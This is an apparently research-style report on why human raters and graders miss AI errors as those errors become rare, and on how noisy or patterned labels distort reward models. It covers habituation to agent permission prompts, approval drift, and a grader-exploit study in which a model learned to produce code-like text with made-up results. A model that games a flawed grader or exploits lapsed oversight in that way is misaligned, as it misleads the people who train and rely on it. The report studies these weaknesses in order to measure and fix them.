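These explanations are compatible, and how much each one contributes probably depends on the task. Someone who clicks through one-line answers may make many errors out of habit, while someone who reads contracts is more likely to stop checking too soon. Attention can also decline over a long session, whatever the error rate.

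### When people see more faults as faults become rare

In other experiments, people reacted to rarity in the opposite way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked students whether each of 1,000 dots, shown one at a time, was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

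People widen their idea of a thing as examples of it become rare, an effect Levari and colleagues call *prevalence-induced concept change*. The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, asked them to be consistent, and offered $10 to the most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, students' idea of blue narrowed.

One of the seven experiments used written material. In it, 84 students acted as an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 proposals for scientific studies, which averaged 25 words each. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching but present it as a remedy for itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

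The company's raters might do the same and, with few serious errors left, start to reject outputs for a slightly stiff tone or an unnecessary caveat. The share of rejected outputs would then fall more slowly than the error rate, and the company might conclude that its policy had stopped improving.

In Levari and colleagues' study, people changed how they judged borderline cases. The results don't show that people become better at catching real errors. Nobody can say exactly where purple ends and blue begins, so the researchers couldn't count hits and misses.

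### How feedback changes the direction

Differences in feedback explain some of the conflict between these findings. Levari and colleagues did not tell people whether their answers were right, whereas researchers in many search experiments do so after every item. Caruso and colleagues reviewed experiments that directly compared performance with and without feedback, and combined the visual search results in their own analysis.

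| Task with rare targets | With feedback on each answer | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Visual search (pooled experiments) | Large shift towards misses | Smaller shift towards misses |
| Classifying items along a continuum | Shift towards misses | Shift towards false alarms |
| Classifying skin lesions | Shift towards misses | Weak shift towards false alarms |
| Matching unfamiliar faces | Shift towards misses | No prevalence effect |
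| Spotting road hazards or cancerous blood cells | Shift towards misses | No reliable shift |

Feedback changes the direction of the criterion shift in some classification tasks, but in search it changes only the size. In the pooled search experiments, feedback on each answer increased the shift by about one standard deviation. Summaries at the end of a block had no detectable effect, but all the evidence on them comes from a single publication.

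Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn from feedback how rare the target is. When nearly all the feedback confirms that "nothing there" was correct, people come to expect no target. Without that feedback, they may wonder whether they are saying "no" too often and begin to accept weaker examples as targets.

If feedback affects misses by teaching people the prevalence, other ways of learning it should have a similar effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* limits the claim about feedback to people who don't already know how common the target is. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback but told people the prevalence before each set of pictures, and found about as many misses as Wolfe had in 2005. In a search for a T among Ls, people can presumably work out the prevalence without feedback, because they recognize a T when they find one.

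Raters often get no feedback on individual judgements, but they can still miss errors because they may know from experience or from their employer that the AI is usually right. How they respond as errors become rarer probably depends on the kind of error. They are likely to miss a larger share of errors that are unmistakable once noticed, such as a wrong invoice total, as people do in search tasks when targets are rare. They may become stricter about qualities without a clear boundary, such as rudeness or overconfidence.

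Both could happen to the same rater. Suppose that in a late week the company's raters catch 50 of the 100 errors and also reject 3% of the correct outputs over tone. Only one in seven of their roughly 350 rejections would be for a real error, and half the errors would get through, but the number of rejections might make their work look careful.

### Why a majority vote may not help

A common way to deal with unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority verdict. This works well if they make different mistakes, but the prevalence effect makes all of them more likely to miss an error when errors are rare.

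*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students received no feedback during the main task, but knew before each block what share of the cells would be cancerous. When that share was 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues then repeatedly drew seven judgements of each image at random and took the majority verdict, which was wrong about an even larger share of the cancerous cells.

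The reason is simple arithmetic. If each person has a probability p of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote of three people is more likely to be right than one person if each person's chance of being right is above one half, and less likely if it is below. When that chance is 48.9%, the majority is right 48.4% of the time. Voting reduced misses at prevalences of 25% and above, where students caught more than half of the cancerous cells.

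Even when raters' average hit rate is above one half, a majority vote can miss more of the subtle errors than a single rater does, because some errors are much harder to see than others. Suppose that 70 of the company's 100 late errors are obvious, and each rater catches 90% of them, while the other 30 are subtle and each rater catches 20%. One rater catches 69 errors on average, six of them subtle. A majority of seven independent raters would catch about 71, including nearly all the obvious errors but only one of the subtle ones. The company would pay for seven times as many judgements and lose most of its examples of subtle errors.

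The group misses some subtle errors partly because of its voting rule. If two rejections out of seven were enough, the group would catch more of these errors but also raise more false alarms. Kunar and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which the prevalence effect shrank when two people searched the same display. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on one remedy, changing the mix of test items that labellers see.

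### From pictures to text and code

Most of this evidence comes from pictures, which people usually judge in seconds. Levari and colleagues tested text directly by using ethics proposals, but the proposals were very short, and the effect was that people widened their idea of what counts as unethical. That test gives little evidence about whether a programmer would overlook a rare bug or a lawyer would overlook a rare false citation.

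The argument about costs should apply beyond pictures, because it holds for any rater who has imperfect evidence and some idea of how often outputs are wrong. But habitual key presses should matter less for work that takes minutes.

Giving up early may matter more, because a rater can often tell whether a text or program is correct by doing extra work. Suppose recalculating an invoice takes two minutes and always reveals any error. At a 20% error rate, the rater finds an error every 10 minutes on average. At 1%, it takes 200 minutes. A rater who can choose whether to check therefore has much less reason to do so late in training, when errors are rarer, and without the check may have too little evidence to reject anything.

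A rater who compares two outputs must choose a winner and can't approve both, so the usual criterion for approving or rejecting an output doesn't apply. But the rater still has to weigh a vague suspicion that output A contains an error against a clear impression that output B is harder to read. When errors are rare, the suspicion is probably unfounded, so choosing A is often sensible. The rater may also stop looking for errors and judge only the style.

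Evans and colleagues' design would work for text. Researchers would put the same wrong outputs into one queue where errors are common and another where they are rare, then compare the hit rates. But the rare-error queue would be slow to review. At a 1% error rate, it would need 5,000 outputs to include 50 wrong ones, and reading them all once at three minutes each would take 250 hours.

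## How approval becomes a habit

Reading for 250 hours takes a rater more than six weeks, and the rater may judge the last outputs differently from the first. *Approval drift* is a rise in approvals over time that changes in output quality do not explain. It has several possible causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | What makes it worse | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Time since the last break | Rest |
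| Habituation, a weakening response to something repeated | The number of similar prompts already answered | A prompt that looks different |
| Complacency, or too much trust in a reliable machine | The machine's good record | Seeing the machine fail |
| A deliberate saving of effort | Careful reading that rarely finds anything | Cheaper checks or larger rewards |

These causes are hard to separate in a real company, because the policy improves while the raters answer more prompts and learn to trust it.

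### Long sessions

Radar operators in the Second World War detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report the few times it moved two steps at once instead of one. They missed more of these double steps after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline a *vigilance decrement*.

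The decline in vigilance has been harder to find in everyday work. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) count only four earlier studies of people doing their real jobs. The wartime radar study found a decline, but a later one with 16 operators did not. Baggage screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes found as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20. In Norway, radiologists found slightly fewer cancers as they read more mammograms without a break.

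Taylor-Phillips and colleagues examined how 360 experts in England had read the mammograms of 1.07 million women. About 1% of the women had cancer, the same as the invented company's late error rate. As the experts read 200 cases without a 20-minute break, the share of cancers they found did not measurably change. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

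This is approval drift by the definition above, yet it seems to have done good, because it spared healthy women unnecessary tests. The Norwegian radiologists also raised fewer false alarms as they went on, but their detection rate fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the criterion rose in both countries. The English experts may have started by recalling many women with only faint signs of cancer, so they could become stricter without missing many more cancers.

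The English data came from a randomised trial, whose main results appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2016. Two experts read each batch of mammograms. In half of the trial, the second expert read the batch in reverse order, so that the two experts would not be tired for the same cases. Reversing the order had no effect on how many cancers they found. The batches were short, with a median of 35 women, so there may have been little fatigue to correct. An earlier study had given some reason to expect the reversal to help. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) found, in records from seven readers, that recall rates were higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

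The reversed order still helped the later analysis. Recalls fell during a batch whichever end the expert started from, so easier cases at one end can't explain the fall.

Raters resemble these experts in some ways. An output stays on the screen until the rater has finished, unlike a blip on a radar, and many raters can choose when to rest. But they may care less about a wrong invoice than a radiologist does about a cancer. The study also covers only changes within a session. The rarity of cancer could cause experts to miss the same share of cancers in the first hour as in the third.

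### Repeated prompts

The most direct evidence of habit comes from programmers who supervise an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running commands or editing files. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked its user for permission before each such action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people read these requests.

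A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

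A person who doesn't read permission prompts may still reject some commands by chance. Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected safe commands at a similar rate, those who caught 5% of the dangerous ones did little better than chance. But Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false-alarm rate, so their sensitivity and criterion can't be calculated.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly people do. The testers were also working on someone else's code in a test environment, and may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder.

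The drop from 17% to 5% may not mean that individual testers got worse. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Even if individual testers did get worse, habituation might not be the only reason. They could also have learned from dozens of safe commands that a dangerous one was unlikely, which is the prevalence effect again.

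A 97% approval rate among ordinary users is weaker evidence of habit, since users would be right to approve that many commands if 97% were acceptable. Anthropic contrasts this rate with how users respond to Claude Code's plans for a piece of work, 39% of which they reject. This suggests that people who click through commands will still stop and think about something else. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and a user can reject a good plan after a change of mind.

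Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, describes one participant who clicked through repeated prompts without looking at them closely and another who sometimes bypassed them from the start. Other participants wanted the agent to stay within one folder, which limits the damage from a bad approval.

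Permission review differs from preference labelling because a permission prompt interrupts the programmer's main work, while judging outputs is the rater's whole job. It would also be obvious if a rater comparing two outputs gave the same answer every time. The closest parallel to permission review is a rater who approves or rejects single outputs from a very good policy, since the right answer is nearly always "approve" and the screen looks the same each time.

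### Trust that grows with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

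Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but some rise in interruptions is almost automatic, because users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer refuse a bad action at the prompt and have to interrupt instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a more sceptical view of the same data and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

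People sometimes interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. When Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the beginning.

If oversight changes this way, the change affects which errors enter the training data. A person who watches an agent work will probably stop it when it deletes the wrong folder, but may never see a wrong figure in the fourth table of its report.

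### When careful reading stops paying

A rater may also approve without reading for a sensible reason. Suppose that careful reading costs one of the company's raters 60 cents of time per output, and that catching an error is worth $5 to them, as a bonus or in some other form. If e is the error rate and careful reading reveals every error, reading pays when

e × $5 > $0.60, or e > 12%

In an early week, with 20% of outputs wrong, each careful reading brings in $1 on average and leaves the rater 40 cents better off. In a late week it brings in 5 cents and leaves the rater 55 cents worse off. A rater who cared only about this sum would read everything early in training and nothing late. More generally,

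lowest error rate at which reading pays = cost of reading / (share of errors caught × value of a catch)

so if careful reading revealed only 80% of the errors, it would pay only above 15%.

A better policy can then lead to worse results. At an error rate of 13%, the raters read all 10,000 outputs and catch all 1,300 errors. At 11%, they read none, and 1,100 errors get through. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua proves a similar result for a worker who gets a recommendation from an AI system and can spend effort to be sure of the right answer. The worker makes that effort only when the recommendation leaves enough doubt, which happens less often when the AI is more precise. The worker's final decisions are perfect if the AI is useless, because the worker always checks, or if the AI never errs, but they are worse in between.

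Real raters can read part of a response instead of all or none of it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) considers a case where a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so a full check saves time on average when the error rate is above 4.5%. The paper tests its theory on an AI reviewer that could look up as many as nine facts, at 3 minutes each. One lookup caught 32% of the defects, and nine caught all of them. With those figures, a single lookup saves time above an error rate of about 1.6%, and the full check saves more time than a single lookup only above about 5.9%.

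The percentages are rough because they come from 25 defective drafts at each level. The AI reviewer also used partial checks too little, and people may behave differently from it. Still, the arithmetic suggests that a rater who responds to incentives will go from careful reading to skimming before they stop reading altogether. Skimming would still catch the obvious errors, so the company might not notice the change.

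*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a programmer who skims a long code change as weighing the effort of reading it closely against the benefit. It cites experiments in which people checked an AI's work more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious to them. On this view, telling raters to be more careful does little, because the instruction doesn't change how much effort careful reading takes or how much they gain from it.

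Paying more might work, but according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), Bastani and Cachon have shown that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. In the company's case, a caught error must be worth at least $3 to a rater at a 20% error rate and $60 at 1%. The weekly bonuses would total $6,000 either way, because there are fewer errors to pay for at the lower rate. However, $60 per error would also give raters a strong incentive to report errors that aren't there, so somebody would have to check their reports.

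### Recruiters and table checkers

Dell'Acqua tested the theory on 181 professional recruiters. Each one reviewed 44 job applications and decided whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters got recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time and others from one that was right 75% of the time, and the instructions told them which. Other groups had a near-perfect AI or none. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback.

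| | No AI | Worse AI (75%) | Better AI (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent much longer on each application than recruiters with the better AI, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. A visibly flawed AI may have made people work harder. That explanation fits the times at least as well as the one the paper's title suggests, that a good AI makes people less attentive.

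The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. A gap of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, those with the worse AI did better (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. He also notes that the two sets of instructions differed in several phrases besides the percentages, so the wording could have affected how people behaved.

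Collins also makes a more basic objection, that the recruiters followed the better AI too little if the aim is only to make good decisions. They would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74% if they had accepted all its recommendations. This objection applies less to raters, because their job is to supply information that the policy doesn't already have, and approving everything supplies none.

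In a larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that people's trust follows an AI's record so closely. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no clear difference to how people judged the next seven. A bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't improve accuracy, although it was only 75 pence.

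People rejected fewer of the AI's figures when rejecting one took more effort because they had to supply the correct figure. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. People who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier also missed more of its errors.

The experiment doesn't show that complacency is rare, because each person judged only ten figures, which leaves little time for a habit to form. Four of the last seven figures were also wrong, and at an error rate of 57%, careful reading is almost always worth the effort. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how raters might treat a poor policy than a good one.

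### Drift over weeks of labelling

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. However, developers seldom publish their raters' judgments week by week, and most available measurements of drift come from other kinds of labelling.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven batches over roughly ten weeks. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Runs of the same label also became more common, clearly so for two of the students, which may mean that they had begun to label without much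 thought.

The students got faster too, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9, but most of the speed-up came before agreement fell. The best predictor of agreement was how close together the three had labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when they labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the longer gaps to exams and coursework deadlines, which spread the later batches over more days.

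Part of the later decline may have occurred because the three students stopped working together, not because they became less careful. They labeled the same tweet within a minute of each other, so they may have been talking in the same room, and agreement of 0.98 is suspiciously high for a subjective question. The study also measures agreement, not correctness, and three students are too few to represent raters in general. It does show that agreement can decline even when the overall figure is good, since agreement for the whole dataset was 0.76, which by convention counts as excellent.

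### Telling drift from real improvement

Objections can become rarer because the work has improved. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from an average of 5.4 per Claude Code session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so at least some of their extra trust was presumably deserved.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code, across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 28% fewer comments. They may have learned to trust good code or stopped looking properly, and the paper leans towards the second explanation. Its main reason is that reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut their comments more, with a correlation of −0.56. If they had only gained justified trust, it argues, they should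 have kept inspecting the code just as closely.

But reviewers usually comment when they find a fault, so the number of comments depends on the quality of the code as well as the effort they put into checking it. If the code got better, a reviewer who still read every line would approve more of it and comment less. Both changes would be largest for the reviewers who were given the most improved code. To tell whether reviewers became less careful or the code got better, someone has to hold the quality of the work constant.

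The company could do this by saving 1,000 outputs from an early week and mixing them into the current queue a few at a time. Raters approved 80% of these outputs when they were new. If they now approve 88%, better outputs can't explain the increase. The method probably understates the drift, because the old outputs may look unfamiliar and their extra errors may make raters more alert.

Comparing new raters with experienced ones avoids that difficulty. Suppose both groups judge the same 1,000 current outputs, and the experienced raters reject 8 while the newcomers reject 25. The newcomers may be more careful or just more nervous, so experts would read the disputed outputs, at most 33 of the 1,000, to find out which. Errors that both groups approve would stay hidden, and experts would find few of them by rereading random approvals. In a late week with a hit rate of 60%, a random sample of 500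 approvals contains about two errors.

Drift within a session is easier to detect. If the software shuffles the outputs, those in the third hour are as good on average as those in the first, so any steady rise in approvals must come from the raters. A partial return to the earlier approval rate after each break, as in the English mammography data, would also suggest that the raters caused the rise.

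Speed is a poor guide to accuracy, though it is easy to record. The English experts became a quarter faster without finding a smaller share of the cancers. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between the time people spent and their accuracy, although slower groups did somewhat better after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

None of these comparisons shows how much harm the drift does. The English experts approved more cases as they went on and still found the cancers, but a company's raters might approve more because they had stopped reading. To tell the difference, the company needs to measure the hit rate, the share of errors its raters catch, using outputs it already knows are wrong. It also needs to keep the difficulty of those errors constant, because even a perfectly attentive rater's hit rate will fall if the remaining errors are harder to see.

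## What a reward model learns when raters err more often than the policy

Suppose a company finds that its raters reject 85% of wrong outputs and only 5% of correct ones. The probability that a rejected output is actually wrong still depends on how often the policy fails.

| | Early week (20% wrong) | Late week (1% wrong) | Late week, habituated raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 85% | 50% |
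| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 1,700 | 85 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 300 | 15 | 50 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 400 | 495 | 198 |
| Rejections that are right | 81% | 15% | 20% |

In the late week, the raters are as careful as before, but 495 of their 580 rejections are mistakes. Habituated raters, who no longer read closely, approve half of the policy's 100 errors, and 80% of their rejections are still wrong.

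The careful raters now also make more mistakes than the policy, misjudging 510 outputs in the late week while the policy gets 100 wrong. With their hit and false-alarm rates, this happens whenever the policy's error rate is below about 5.6%.

Someone who read the rejected outputs to learn what the policy does badly would mostly read good work, but the labels may still be useful for training.

### The gap between right and wrong outputs

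Suppose an approved output earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, correct outputs earn 1 − F on average and wrong ones earn 1 − H, so

average reward gap = (1 − F) − (1 − H) = H − F

This formula does not include the error rate, so the gap is 0.80 in both the early and the late week. With habituated raters, it is 0.48. Most rejections in the late week are mistaken, but raters are still 17 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one, and a reward model with enough examples can learn that difference.

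Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse how this gap affects GRPO, a method that compares several outputs for the same prompt. In their theory, training improves the policy when the gap is positive, has no consistent effect when it is zero, and worsens the policy when it is negative. They tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the graders' verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

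| Reward gap | Wrong programs approved | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning did stall near zero and reverse below it. At a gap of 0.3, approving wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. But this model failed most problems, and the theory implies that the order should change once a policy is nearly always right. With large groups, the average difference in advantage between correct and wrong outputs is

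(H − F) / standard deviation of the rewards

When almost every output is correct, false alarms become the main source of variation in the rewards, which makes the denominator much larger. For the company's careful raters, the formula gives 79% of the value for perfect raters in an early week but only 34% in a late one. For the habituated raters it gives 31% in the late week, because they raise fewer false alarms, which nearly makes up for their extra misses.

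False alarms also affect how quickly the last errors disappear. In Rad and colleagues' model, if graders never reject correct outputs, the error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If they sometimes do, it falls in proportion to 1/t, so reducing the error rate to a tenth takes ten times as much training instead of about three times as much.

Training also withstood many random mistakes in other experiments. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a larger model on simple Python problems while reversing the verdicts on whole groups of outputs. The average score stayed within one percentage point of training without reversals when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about two points at 30%. It dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates were quite uncertain, and at 20% the data were consistent with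 anything from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain.

Reversing a whole group does fairly little damage. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so if 20% of groups are reversed, the other 80% outweigh them and 60% of the average signal remains. Reversing individual outputs did more damage. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891, though the result for individual outputs comes from only two runs. A rater's mistakes are probably more like these individual reversals.

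### Mistakes with a pattern

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders and concludes that the pattern of the mistakes matters more than their number. Random mistakes mostly slow training down, but the policy can learn something false from consistent ones.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with arithmetic problems and a deliberately broken grader. One version rejected correct answers written in a certain format. Training took longer, but the model changed its format and ended up about as accurate as with a sound grader. Another version approved anything that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When it was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6% because the model learned to write code-like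 text with made-up results. Accuracy could collapse even when the grader approved very few wrong answers at the start.

The effect of the company's 495 false alarms therefore depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern. If the raters make them at random, the reward model can learn little from them. But suppose 300 of them are for outputs that begin without a greeting. The reward model then has 300 consistent examples of a rule against omitting the greeting, and only 85 caught errors, which may be of many different kinds. It could easily learn the greeting rule first.

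The gap in approval rates between correct and incorrect outputs can also be large on average but negative for one kind of error. Suppose raters approve 95% of correct outputs and 97% of outputs that confidently misquote a contract. The gap for misquotations is then −0.02, so the labels slightly favour them, although the overall gap could still be close to 0.80.

The gap may also shrink as a policy improves, because the remaining errors are harder to see. Gupta and Joshi cite an AI grader whose hit rate fell from 68% to 17% as the system it checked became stronger. If the hit rate of the company's raters also fell to 17% while they still rejected 5% of correct outputs, their gap would be 0.12.

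Wrong labels that reflect a model's own typical mistakes may be especially hard to overcome, but the evidence is mixed. Two 2026 papers report results that conflict less than their titles suggest. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes training on wrong reference answers that models had produced. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that most results stayed close to those from clean training when up to 30% of the labels were wrong in this way, though some models coped much better than others.

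Not every consistent mistake spreads. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tests that were too lenient but still distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones on average. The incorrect programs that passed did not become more common during training, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

### Faulty tests and answer keys

An automatic grader has no lapses of attention, but its wrong rejections can still outnumber the policy's errors when those errors are rare. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and approved no incorrect ones. If a model with a 1% error rate answered 1,000 such problems, the checker would reject about 113 answers, but only 10 of them would be incorrect.

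Audits have found many correct answers that were rejected. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and most of these differed from the expected answer only in language, format or notation. Another audit tested four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers on rewritten versions of correct answers. The strictest accepted 53.8% of these versions and the most lenient accepted 95.2%.

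Software tests more often err in the other direction, by accepting wrong code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI systems repair faults in real programs. For 28.5% of a sample of its tasks, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

The reference answers can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report faults in 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in 62% of a sample of database-query problems. A few such faults hardly matter while a model is weak. But if the reference answers are wrong on 3% of questions and the model on 1%, about three-quarters of the model's apparent failures are errors in the reference answers. A developer who trains the model on those apparent failures teaches it the same errors.

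When a model's scores are nearly perfect, it makes sense to have experts read every apparent failure, since there are few of them. This review can find correct answers that the grader rejected, but not wrong answers that it approved.

### Swapped choices

A label may also record a preference that the rater barely holds. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people recruited online each compare 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, participants saw the chosen answer alone on a new page and had to justify choosing it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

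One participant picked an answer that explained the name "morning star" by linking Lucifer with the planet Venus. The participant then saw the rival answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information".

"Unnoticed" may be too strong for some of these cases. In 69 of them, the justification fitted the answer the person originally chose, which suggests some memory of it. Only 42 justifications drew on the swapped answer, and 71 were too vague to match to either. Some people may have noticed the swap, assumed it was a fault in the website and carried on.

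The experiment suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a weak way to check whether the software recorded them correctly. It doesn't show that the original choices were bad, because the swap came after the choice. A more worrying sign for the labels is that participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

Replacing people with AI judges did not clearly solve the problem. When Wu falsely told 15 AI judges that they had chosen the other answer, nine of them almost always corrected the claim. But when Wu reported their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical judge changed its answer about 91% of the time.

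### What flipped labels do to a reward model

In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic data set after flipping some of the labels at random. For a small model, flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the usual gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. For a larger model, it took 32.6%. Accuracy on clean test pairs changed little. The small model lost 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped.

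The Bradley–Terry model shows how this can happen. Suppose 90% of raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and a share s of the labels is then flipped. The share of labels that favour A becomes

0.9(1 − s) + 0.1s

and the reward model, if it fits the labels perfectly, sets the score gap to match.

| Labels flipped | Labels favouring A | Score gap | Ranks A first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | Yes |
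| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | Yes |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | Yes |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Tie |

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer it scores higher, so accuracy can stay the same while the gap between the scores shrinks. A smaller gap is not necessarily harmful, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which would cancel out a change that shrank all differences equally. It does harm when quality affects the scores less relative to irrelevant features.

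In Wu's experiment, length was one such thing. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were flipped. When half the labels were flipped, the scores bunched near zero and the ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15. But the order of the scores still partly followed length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to 200 prompts. The more labels had been flipped, the less these picks improved on a random choice, and with half flipped there was no improvement. Yet the scores the faulty models gave their own picks kept rising as they had more answers to choose from. Wu used the reward model trained on unflipped labels, rather than people, to judge the picks, so the result shows how far the faulty models departed from that model.

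Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is the most surprising result, because a flipped label on a clear case contradicts the rest of the data more strongly and might be expected to do more damage. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute more to what a reward model learns, but did not test this separately. If the result holds up, it matters for a late week, when nearly all pairs consist of two correct outputs and are likely to be close.

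A company's own accuracy check would probably reveal even less than Wu's, for two reasons:

- The test labels usually come from the same raters as the training labels. If the raters all overlook the same error, a reward model that overlooks it too gets full marks.
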